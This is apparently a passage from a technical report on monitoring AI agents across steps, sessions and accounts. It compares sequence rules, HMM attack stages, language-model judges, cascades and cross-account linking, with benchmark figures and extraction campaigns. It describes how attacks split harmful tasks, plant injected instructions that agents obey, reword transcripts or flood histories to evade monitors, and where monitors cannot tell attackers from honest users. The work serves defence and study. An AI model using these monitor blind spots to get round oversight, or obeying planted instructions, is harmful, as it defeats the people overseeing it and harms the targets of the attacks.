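A stateful monitor uses earlier activity to evaluate the current step, so it can assess the login page, the password email and the mailing script together if they appear in the same session. It still has to detect that the pieces belong to one plan, without blocking the many legitimate sessions that contain similar pieces.

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by which part of the session it sees, when it runs, and what it scores. In the payroll example, a monitor that runs after the session could read everything, but the attacker would already have the file. One that runs before each tool call could hold the outgoing email. It could score whether anything in the conversation looks malicious, or whether the agent's next action would be harmful.

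| Design | What it sees | When it runs | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences | The session's earlier actions | Before each action | Whether the actions match a listed chain |
| Hidden Markov model | Measurements of recent tool calls | At each tool call | Which stage of an attack the call probably belongs to |
| Language-model judge | The conversation so far | At each message, or only when the agent acts | How malicious the conversation or the action looks |
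| Cascade | Often the same text at every level | A cheap check always, a costly one sometimes | Whether the case needs a closer look, then whether to block it |

### Fixed sequences of actions

The simplest design keeps a list of dangerous sequences and looks for them in the session's history. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program of this kind, which sits between an agent and its tools and checks for seven sequences. One is data theft, in which the agent reads a sensitive file, encodes it and sends it to an outside address. The others are harvesting credentials, installing something that persists, gaining extra privileges, tampering with a software package, opening a remote connection and destroying data.

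Each step in a sequence has a type of action and a text pattern. The program searches the history for an action that fits step one, then for a later action that fits step two, and so on. Unrelated actions in between don't prevent a match. Every sequence has a minimum number of matching steps, so the program can raise an alert before the last step.

An analyst can see exactly which actions matched, but the program can find only sequences that someone has written down. None of the seven sequences describes a fraudulent payment, for example.

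Yang's tests don't measure how well the sequences work, because every scenario was a single action and the test software cleared the session after each one, so no sequence could build up. Switching off the session tracker therefore left accuracy unchanged on both test sets, at 95.0 percent on 300 scenarios and 95.4 percent on another 630. Deployers should also check whether an alert can block an action. In the published algorithm, an alert raises an action's risk rating but isn't shown changing the decision to allow or block it, although one of the paper's illustrations shows an alert blocking the final step.

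### ChainWatch and hidden stages

ChainWatch, the design that would turn each MCP call into 20 numbers, is meant to infer how far an attack has progressed. It uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a series of observations comes from a series of states that can't be observed directly. The model contains the probability of starting in each state, of moving from one state to another, and of each state producing particular observations. It uses these probabilities to calculate the most likely series of states from the observations.

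In ChainWatch, the observations are the 20 numbers for each call, and the hidden states are six stages of an attack. Narayan and colleagues adapted these from the promptware kill chain:

1. Reconnaissance: the agent lists tools or samples them quickly.
2. Trust building: ordinary calls establish a normal pattern.
3. Injection: instructions appear in what a tool returns.
4. Escalation: the agent moves from reading to writing, or to more sensitive material.
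5. Lateral movement: calls cross to other servers or change another agent's settings.
6. Exfiltration: the agent sends out data that it read earlier.

The model has no state for a harmless session, so it must assign an attack stage to every call, even in honest work. Five rules applied to the last ten calls then determine which patterns of stages trigger an alert.

| Rule | Pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
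| R1 | Reconnaissance, followed directly by access to sensitive data | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data flows involving two or more servers | Warning |
| R3 | A late-stage read, then within five calls a network call carrying that data | Block |
| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A change to a configuration at stage 4 or later | Block |

In the paper's banking example, an attacker uses a customer's agent to send money to the attacker's account. The agent makes four calls.

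| Call | Stage | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Check balance | 1, reconnaissance | None |
| List payees | 2, trust building | None |
| Add payee | 4, escalation | R4 warns, because the stage jumped from 2 to 4 |
| Transfer money | 6, exfiltration | R3 blocks the call |

The last row doesn't quite fit R3, which requires a late-stage read. Both reads in this example came early, and the stage 4 call was a write. If an engineer coded R3 as worded in the paper, the transfer would probably get only another R4 warning, for the jump from stage 4 to stage 6.

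Now suppose an honest customer asks the agent to pay a plumber for the first time. The agent checks the balance, looks for the plumber among the saved payees, adds the plumber and sends the money. These are the same four calls in the same order, so they would trigger the same rules. The timing might differ a little, but none of the 20 numbers records whether the customer asked for the payment. Narayan and colleagues say the rules target patterns that don't appear in harmless work. They name only R2 as a likely source of false alarms, but R4 looks at least as likely to cause them. A bank could still use the alert to ask the customer to confirm the new payee outside the conversation, which would take an honest customer a few seconds.

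The ten-call window is longer than the four to seven calls that Narayan and colleagues found in documented attacks. But if enough ordinary calls separate the read from the transfer, R3's five-call limit runs out before the transfer. The model also treats jumps of more than two stages as unlikely, so it may assign smoother labels that hide some of the jumps R4 needs to detect.

ChainWatch has not been built, so no one yet knows how often any of this would happen. Training it requires recorded sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack, with each stage labelled, and Narayan and colleagues found no benchmark that provides them. Instead, they traced five published attacks through the design on paper and assigned the stages themselves. This shows what the rules would do if the model labelled every call correctly, but it doesn't measure detection or false-positive rates.

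### Language-model judges on 6,200 transcripts

A language model can read a session's history without anyone listing sequences or defining stages. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this on about 6,200 agent transcripts.

The decomposition-attack data uses 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen requests each, and 583 harmless tasks with a similar structure. Gemma 4, an open Google model, wrote the agent's replies and tool calls and made up the tools' results. Another 582 transcripts mix harmless requests into the harmful tasks, and in 1,644 more the agent refuses partway through. The prompt-injection data continues 2,828 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test environment. The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of these and ignores it in 947.

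They tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 used general models with written instructions and three used guard models. Most monitors gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10 at each step they examined. The AUC here measures how well the highest score in each transcript separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

The table shows four of the configurations, all running on Gemma 4. The detection rates are measured at a false alarm rate of at most 10 percent on harmless transcripts.

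| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: detected | Injection: AUC | Injection: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 | Over 99% |
| Suspicious quotes that another call picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | Over 99% |

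Reading the history raised detection of decomposition attacks from 78 percent to about 95 percent. Still, 78 percent is high for a monitor that sees one message at a time, so many of these transcripts must contain a step that looks bad by itself, such as logging in with someone else's password. That makes them easier to catch than the well-split tasks in the previous section.

What the monitor was asked to rate made the biggest difference on injections. When it rated the intent of the conversation, it did barely better than guessing. When it rated the agent's current action, given the same history, it caught nearly everything. Rating intent worked poorly because the planted instruction appears in every injection transcript, including those where the agent ignores it. A monitor that reacts to malicious text therefore gives a high score whether or not the agent followed the instruction. The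 intent monitor gave the maximum score to 63 percent of the transcripts in which the agent had behaved correctly.

The benchmark counts those alarms as false, which makes sense for a monitor that stops the agent. But a blue team might still find them useful. If the office assistant ignores a stranger's order to attach the payroll file, the team would want to know that someone sent the order. A deployer could log alarms about content for investigation and block the agent only when an alarm is about its actions.

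Refusals cause a similar problem. When an agent refused to take what would have been its first harmful action, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of transcripts on most models because of earlier steps. The intent monitor often flagged the refusal itself, with average scores above 8 on nearly every model, because a refusal to help with fraud shows that someone asked for that help.

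Mixing in harmless steps did little to hide the attacks. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, which lengthened the average harmful transcript from 30 to 42 messages. Detection on Gemma 4 fell by one to five percentage points. However, they placed the requests at random, and an attacker could choose ones that give the harmful steps an innocent explanation. In a separate trial, a model had up to five attempts to reword each caught transcript so that it would get past the monitor. It succeeded on no more than 5 of 40 transcripts in any setting. The model could change the wording but not the agent's actions, so the trial doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an attacker who can plan a different attack.

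The guard models did well on decomposition attacks, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.93. Their AUCs were lower on injections, at 0.80 for the two Llama Guard configurations and 0.63 for Qwen3Guard. These models sort content into categories of harm, and none of their categories covers an agent that obeys someone other than its user.

### Alarms inside the harm window

An alarm counts as well timed in this benchmark if it falls in the harm window, which Pramod and colleagues define as

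W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action. O_exec is the first tool call at or after the message in which the agent commits to the attacker's overall goal. In the phishing example that opens this report's account of timing, E = 25 and O_exec = 68, so the window is 44 messages long, counting both ends. An alarm at message 14, when the agent only drafts the email, is too early to count.

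The monitor that judged the agent's action in context raised its first alarm inside the window in 95 percent of harmful transcripts with injections, but in only 43 percent of those with decomposition attacks. The best of the 14 general-model monitors on Gemma 4 was one that worked from quotes, and it reached 50 percent on decomposition attacks. These figures overstate performance because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold using the test data. With a threshold set on separate harmless transcripts, the action monitor's figure fell to 21 percent. Its first alarm came too early in 74 percent of the harmful transcripts and too late in fewer than 1 percent.

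The researchers examined 21 of these early alarms and found that 18 flagged preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, so the labels were probably a little late, and only one was a mistake. The intent monitor also scored lower because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. Moving those alarms to the agent's next message raised its score from 17 to 41 percent.

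The labels are uncertain too. A language model chose E for each decomposition transcript, and a model from another company chose the same message in 27 of the 40 transcripts it labelled. So the low scores partly reflect disagreement about when harm begins. A deployer would welcome an alarm at the drafting stage, as long as honest people drafting similar emails, such as staff preparing security training, don't also trigger it.

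The length of the window determines what kind of response is possible. For injections, the two-message median leaves a person no time to step in, because the agent states what it will do and then makes the tool call, so the monitor has to run before the call and hold it automatically. For decomposition attacks, the ten-message median covers about two or three of the user's requests and the agent's work on each. An alarm at the start of that window could pause the session before the user asks for the rest. However, the benchmark counts messages, not minutes, and an attacker who sends requests by script could get through ten messages very quickly. An automatic pause followed by human review is therefore safer than waiting for a person to decide whether to pause.

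### Harm that appears only after assembly

A monitor that reads the whole session can still fail to recognise the harm. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, studied attacks on a team of agents in which three agents each write a piece of text that looks like part of an ordinary report. The final agent then assembles the pieces into a program that steals credentials.

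They prove a limit on any monitor that looks at one piece at a time:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ ε

Here ε is the total variation distance between attack pieces and ordinary ones, as the monitor sees them. This is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two kinds of text. If ε is 0.02, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 percent can catch at most 3 percent of attack pieces. Using a larger or better-trained model can't raise this limit, but giving the monitor different information can.

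But reading more text at once wasn't enough by itself. On material from AgentDojo, a trained detector had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the attack was only cut into pieces. The AUC fell to about 0.50 when the pieces looked ordinary, and stayed there when Hu and Wang joined them end to end. A check for whether the pieces could fit together into one object reached 1.00.

Hu and Wang also ran the full attack 50 times on each of four open models. It succeeded in 58 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the model, despite monitors that examined individual pieces or followed visible data paths. A gate that decoded the assembled text before it ran stopped every attempt. But they had configured the gate in advance for the family of encoding to be used, so this result is an upper limit rather than a deployable defence. It still suggests putting a check directly in front of any tool that runs code,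 because the program has to be in executable form at that point.

A monitor can also score well on a benchmark by relying on the length of a run instead of its content. On R-Judge, a public collection of agent runs, a classifier given only the lengths of the runs reached an AUC of 0.94. Its AUC fell to chance when the attacks had the same lengths as the harmless runs. Length would help less on Pramod and colleagues' main set, where the harmful and harmless decomposition transcripts are closer in length, averaging 30 and 28 messages.

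### False alarms add up over a run

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a harmless step with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of K steps is

1 − (1 − a)ᴷ

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of steps has about a 7 percent chance of raising a false alarm during a 70-step run. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of steps, the chance is about 50 percent. A deployer with 10,000 harmless 70-step sessions a day would get nearly 700 false alarms from the better of these monitors. To keep false alarms to 0.1 percent of sessions, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 70,000.

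A real monitor's mistakes are not independent across steps. If something about a session, such as its subject, triggers false alarms, the monitor may flag many steps in that session and none in others. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step, the share of 70-step sessions with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 1 to 70 percent, depending on how the mistakes cluster. A deployer therefore has to measure the rate on whole sessions.

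*E-valuator* (2025) describes a way to do this. The deployer collects harmless runs, records the highest score in each one, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those highest scores exceeds it. With 1,000 harmless runs and a target of 1 percent, the threshold would be near the tenth-highest of these scores, or slightly higher to allow for sampling error. The deployer would have to repeat this if agents started doing longer jobs, because longer runs give the score more chances to exceed the threshold.

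A particular monitor may also be unable to meet a strict limit on false alarms. Pramod and colleagues' limit of 10 percent applies to whole transcripts. When they tried 2 percent with three of their main monitors on both kinds of attack, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave the highest possible score to more than 2 percent of harmless transcripts. No threshold can separate those transcripts from attacks with the same score. Even 2 percent would be far too high for a busy service, as the earlier calculations on rare attacks showed.

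*AgentForesight* (2026) also found high false alarm rates when models checked agents' runs step by step for errors that would make the task fail. General-purpose models raised false alarms on 43 to 98 percent of runs that had no such error. A model trained for the job did so on only 2.4 percent, but it correctly located the error in only 60 percent of failed runs. These were ordinary failures, not attacks, so the rates may differ for attacks, but a monitor checking for attacks at every step also has repeated chances to be wrong.

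*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) looked at 510 alarms from four combinations of agent safety monitor and dataset. Depending on the combination, between 39 and 58 percent of the alarms were about safe runs. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so an analyst couldn't save much time by starting with the highest-scoring ones.

### Cheap checks that call costly ones

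A judge that rereads the session at every message has more to read each time. Suppose a session has 70 messages of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Reading it once takes 14,000 tokens. Rereading everything so far at each new message takes 497,000, about 35 times as many. A deployer can reduce this total by running the judge only when the agent is about to act.

Asking the judge to reason at length before scoring also takes much more compute, and it may not help. Pramod and colleagues tested four sets of instructions with and without this reasoning. On Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter open model, reasoning used 38 to 113 times as many output tokens and slightly lowered the AUC on decomposition attacks every time. On Gemma 4, it raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04. Asking the judge about the agent's action instead of the conversation's intent had a far larger effect on detecting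 injections and required almost no extra compute.

A cascade, in which a costly check runs only on what a cheap one flags, also saves money when monitoring conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers read the model's answer along with the preceding conversation. An earlier system checked requests and answers separately, and attackers beat it by scattering a forbidden question through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words. Such an answer can look harmless without the request.

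The system first runs a probe on the model that is writing the answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a separate classifier and combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The full system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that runs on every exchange.

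People hired to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence that the system works for its narrow purpose, but the test didn't cover tasks split into harmless-looking requests. Honest users also rarely need details about making such weapons, which helps keep false alarms low. A monitor for office email is unlikely to have so few, because attackers and employees ask for the same things.

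Like any cascade of this kind, Anthropic's can't catch an attack that its lightweight first check missed. Yang instead had a language model review every action that the rules had not blocked. This cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 5.4 to 0.8 percent, but raised the share of safe actions that set off an alarm from 2.3 to 9.0 percent. A company whose agent can delete production data might accept the extra false alarms, but a programmer who has to deal with each one might not.

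Anthropic also uses a cascade to check the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. A fast filter outputs a single yes-or-no token, and a model reasons about the action only if the filter flags it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. It also doesn't receive the tools' outputs, so text planted in a web page can't influence it directly. It can still detect that an action is unrelated to the user's request.

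besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the classifier raised false alarms on 0.4 percent of 10,000 real requests inside the company. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial data-leak tasks and 17 percent of 52 cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. If each action independently had a 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm, about a quarter of 70-step runs would include one.

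A monitor for very long sessions needs a way to avoid rereading the history. Yang's judge sends the model only the new text and a summary of its previous verdict, as long as less than 20 percent of the material has changed and the changes are at the end. In a simulation of 100 sessions with 50 turns each, this cut estimated token use by 87 percent. The simulation never called a language model, so it didn't test whether the verdicts stayed as good. The verdicts might get worse, because a detail that seemed unimportant can become decisive later. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete all compressed files, a summary that reads "no risk so far" leaves out the fact that one of them is the only copy of an important document.

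A safer summary would keep facts as well as verdicts: which sensitive files the agent has read, which outside text it has seen, what it has created or deleted, and which permissions it has gained. The deployer's software could easily update this list from the tool-call log and give it to the judge with the latest messages. The list would also be short enough to keep after the session ends, in case the attacker continues in a new one.

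## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

Most monitors discard session data when a session ends, but an attacker can keep the model's output and use it later. For example, an attacker might get a login page on Monday and a password email on Wednesday, and learn roughly which requests the model will refuse. If the attacker asks for a mailing script on Friday, a monitor that has no record of the earlier sessions sees only that request.

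In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers' software split the operation into small jobs that looked defensive, such as checking whether a set of credentials was valid. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. To do that during an attack, a provider has to know which sessions belong together.

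### Linking signals and linking errors

A provider can use several signals to link sessions, and each can fail in two ways.

| Signal | What it links | How it can split one attacker | How it can merge strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Sessions under one login | The attacker has several accounts | Several people share a login, or a reseller stands behind it |
| Payment | Accounts that use one card | Each account has its own card | An employer pays for all its staff |
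| Timing | Accounts that start, stop or change task together | The accounts keep different hours | Thousands of people start work at nine |
| Network address | Accounts behind one address | The traffic arrives through many proxies | A university puts its students behind one address |
| Similar requests | Accounts that ask for the same thing in much the same way | The wording or the subject varies | A popular template or a homework question circulates |

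If a provider treats one attacker's accounts as belonging to several customers, each account's history may contain too little of the attack to raise an alarm. If it links accounts that belong to different people, it can mistake their unrelated activity for a single attack and block people who have done nothing wrong. A looser rule for linking accounts makes the first error less common but the second more common. A match on two signals is better evidence than a match on one, since few strangers share both a payment card and a daily schedule.

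### Magnet

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, links sessions by account and records which capabilities each account has obtained. Security experts first list the capabilities and specify which ones each known attack needs. A language model then reads the assistant's side of each session and marks whether the assistant provided each capability. It doesn't read the user's messages, because the user's stated reason for wanting something, such as a login page, doesn't change how it works.

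Magnet combines the sessions with a logical OR, so the account has a capability if at least one session produced it:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the lists from the separate sessions and V is the account's list. Magnet flags the account when V contains a chosen share of the parts of any known attack.

Suppose the experts divide a phishing attack into five parts: a copied login page (A), a form that stores what visitors type (B), a password-reset email (C), a mailing script (D) and a list of staff addresses (E). The provider flags any account that has four of the five.

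| Session | What the assistant produced | This session (ABCDE) | Account so far (ABCDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Login page | 10000 | 10000 |
| 2 | Soup recipe | 00000 | 10000 |
| 3 | Password-reset email | 00100 | 10100 |
| 4 | Another login page | 10000 | 10100 |
| 5 | Mailing script | 00010 | 10110 |
| 6 | Form that stores entries | 01000 | 11110 |

Magnet flags the account after session 6, although no session produced more than one part. The soup recipe and the second login page made no difference, so unrelated or repeated work doesn't hide the parts.

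If sessions 5 and 6 had taken place under another account, each account would have two parts and neither would trigger an alarm. But a freelance web developer could easily collect the same four parts in a month of honest work. A yes is never reset, so a busy account can only get closer to the threshold. The provider could let old entries expire, but then it might miss a patient attacker.

Isak and Dressman first measured how much an attacker gains by using separate sessions. They split each of two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device, into parts. They gave the parts to nine models in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in a new session for each part. They ran each combination of task, model and method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

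| How the model received the parts | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| One turn | 18.7% |
| Several turns of one session | 26% |
| Separate sessions | 37.4% |

Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failed attempts when the parts were in separate sessions. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, using separate sessions did not meaningfully increase the success rate.

A run counted as a success if it earned at least half of the points on a checklist, so some successful runs lacked important parts. A flaw in the checklist also let GPT-5.6-sol earn the point for a login page without a "demo" label in 21.7 percent of its phishing runs, even though it produced no login page in those runs. Such points alone can't make a run a success, but they make success easier to reach.

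They then compared three detectors, all using the same language model, on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. Another, based on *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), kept the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history and judged those together. The third was Magnet. Its precision in the table follows from its other two figures.

| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
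|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from looking beyond one session. Magnet beat the 20-message detector by three percentage points, or only about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks.

Isak and Dressman argue that Magnet is harder to mislead, because an attacker can flood the 20-message detector with copies of one message until they displace the other evidence. When they repeated one session's messages 25 times, that detector's detection rate fell from 59 to 43 percent, and Magnet's fell from 73 to 66 percent. With 15 copies, however, the 20-message detector caught 71 percent of attacks and Magnet caught 62 percent. Each rate comes from a sample of 100 attacks, so only the large gaps at 20 and 25 copies are strong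 evidence. Padding the history with harmless sessions had little effect on any of the detectors, although Isak and Dressman claim in their introduction that it weakens the 20-message one.

Magnet's false alarms would be a problem on a large service. If half of the scenarios were harmless, its precision implies about six false alarms in 168, or 3.6 percent. At that rate, a provider with a million honest customers would wrongly flag about 36,000 of them. An alarm from Magnet could justify a closer look at an account, but not an automatic ban.

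Magnet also depends on the attacker using one account, carrying out an attack that the experts have already listed, and not changing tactics to avoid detection. An attacker can break any of these assumptions. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment cards, devices, login tokens or network addresses, but they did not test any of these methods.

### Grouping similar requests from many accounts

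Brown and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't need to know who owns an account. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses the embedding to group the request with similar earlier ones from any account. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or its group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse. About 99 percent of requests skip this last step, with almost no added delay.

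To test it, the researchers built an attack in which a weak model plans a hacking exercise and hands small jobs, described as ordinary engineering, to a stronger model through separate accounts. The weak model solved none of the hard exercises alone, but it solved 36.7 to 40 percent with this help. A monitor that checked one session at a time caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

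The researchers hid the attacks in harmless coding and web-browsing traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75 percent at a false-positive rate of 2.7 percent. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 65.8 percent and the ordinary one 55 percent, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent.

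In that larger test, an attack of 272 conversations would be mixed with 27,200 harmless ones, and the monitor would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones. Attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor's advantage shrinks as the harmless traffic grows.

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring groups and delay review. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several related groups. The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same jailbreak when they switch accounts.

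Liao and colleagues propose searching for past requests that serve the same hidden goal, even if they concern different subjects. This should suit split tasks better, since a login page and a mailing script share little wording. They present the method as a way to decide what to review, not as a complete defence, and acknowledge that attackers could evade it by spreading the requests over several accounts.

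A deployer can look for similar links between its own agents. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) considers an attacker who plants related instructions for several independent agents at different times. To detect this, the paper adds a second stage that connects incidents after monitors have examined each session. For example, if a company's support chatbot and coding agent both encountered odd instructions in the same week, the company could investigate the two incidents as one attack.

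### The limit when accounts are unlinkable

Suppose one new account asks for the login page, a second for the email and a third for the mailing script. One attacker may have opened all three accounts and be combining the answers on a private computer, or three strangers may each have wanted one thing. The provider's records can be identical in both cases. A monitor that uses only those records will then make the same decisions in both, so it must either let the attacker finish or block a stranger.

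Sun and colleagues prove that no amount of computing power removes this limit. The limit also applies to anything the provider calculates from the requests, such as embeddings, risk scores or the model's draft answers, because these would be the same in both cases. The proof does not cover independent evidence, such as confirmation that one person owns two of the accounts, which the provider could use to tell the cases apart.

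They also calculate what protection would cost. Suppose the attacker tries once and the attack requests look exactly like honest requests for the same pieces. The lowest attack success rate that any defender can achieve, measured on the task it protects least well, is

attack success = 1 − B/D

B is the number of honest requests that the defender blocks. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task by blocking, for each one, the piece that the fewest honest users want. In the paper's data, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests, or 17.5 percent. A defender that is allowed to block only 1 percent of them, about 114, could not reduce the attack success rate below about 94 percent.

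The defence can still work if the monitor can recognise honest users. Suppose the honest requests for mailing scripts all come from established agencies that ask for them regularly, while the attacker's request comes from a new account. The monitor can then allow the agencies and block the new account. In the most favourable case Sun and colleagues studied, a rule like this stopped every attack and blocked 0.8 percent of honest requests. When the honest users also had new accounts, stopping every attack required blocking 17.5 percent of honest requests.

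Retries remove this advantage, because a blocked attacker can return as another newcomer and try again. Honest newcomers also retry, so a defender that kept blocking everyone unfamiliar would soon exceed its limit on false blocks. With that limit at 1 percent, attack success rises from zero with one attempt to 37 percent with two and 92 percent with sixteen, even in the favourable arrangement.

The attacker also learns from each decision what gets through, but the defender doesn't find out whether a block stopped an attacker or a customer. In simulations, attackers who adapted using only these decisions succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for attackers who didn't adapt.

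Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on their 91 tasks and 11,393 matched honest requests, which ask for the same pieces as the attacks. They let each policy block at most 1 percent of the matched requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. They set the thresholds on one group of tasks and measured the results on another. The table gives results for attackers who tried once.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched honest requests blocked | Within both limits? |
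|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Four policies, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| A judge that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | Yes |
| A word-based classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | No |
| A judge that also sees descriptions of the tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | No |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | No |
| Exact knowledge of what each request provides, combined for all users | 0% | 22.3% | No |

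The last policy shows that better understanding of the requests would not solve the problem. It had exact information about which piece each request provided, but it combined pieces from unrelated people and blocked more than a fifth of the honest requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest requests, but every attack that used new accounts succeeded.

On 11 further task families that were new to the defences, at least 99 percent of attacks got past every policy within the limits on the first attempt, and all did by the second. These figures apply when many honest users want the same pieces. With only one honest request for each attack request, the best policy held attack success to 39.8 percent on the first attempt, but attack success rose to 84.2 percent by the fifth.

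Brown and colleagues' monitor did much better in their own tests than its adaptation did here. Their harmless traffic was general coding and browsing, with no honest requests chosen to resemble the attacks, and they accepted more false alarms. The original monitor also uses the agent's whole context, while the adaptation used only the requests. Grouping similar requests probably helps most when attackers ask for something unusual, and little when honest customers ask for the same thing every day.

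The experiments used artificial programming tasks and honest requests written by models. They also assumed that attackers could keep their accounts from being linked, so they don't show how often real attackers manage this. The best public evidence on that comes from model extraction.

### Extraction campaigns with thousands of accounts

Providers usually call model extraction "distillation", which is also the name of a legitimate method for making a small model from a large one. An extraction campaign can involve millions of questions without any single account looking especially busy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes one set of campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic later linked another to Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The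 table also includes two days of a campaign against OpenAI, which Johnson describes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | More than 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | More than 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
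| OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

An office worker could easily send 26 messages a day, and almost anyone could send four. A per-account limit would have to be very low to stop campaigns like these. However, some accounts may have sent far more than the average.

Anthropic connected the accounts through other signals. The DeepSeek accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot AI used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which separate customers would be unlikely to do together.

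The requests were also repetitive. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. An extraction campaign needs this volume because a model can't learn much from a handful of answers, whereas a phishing attack may need only five. Providers' success in finding extraction campaigns doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because these attackers left evidence linking their requests, and a small split task might not leave such evidence.

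Bans don't end a campaign if the attacker has spare accounts. Anthropic describes proxy services that resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that looks at one account at a time sees only part of such a campaign, but treating the whole network as one attacker would count the other customers' requests as part of the attack.

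According to Johnson, OpenAI first saw low-level activity from the campaign in the table on 1 July but did not fully disrupt the campaign until 28 July, by which time the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The attackers wanted the model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes as the model's internal record of working through a task. They took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to reveal it in another, so a monitor that looked at either conversation alone would have missed the connection.

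OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence, so outsiders can't check how it linked them. Besides banning accounts, OpenAI tightened sign-up controls, expanded network monitoring and fixed the flaw that let reasoning move between conversations. The fix works against any number of accounts, including those OpenAI never linked.

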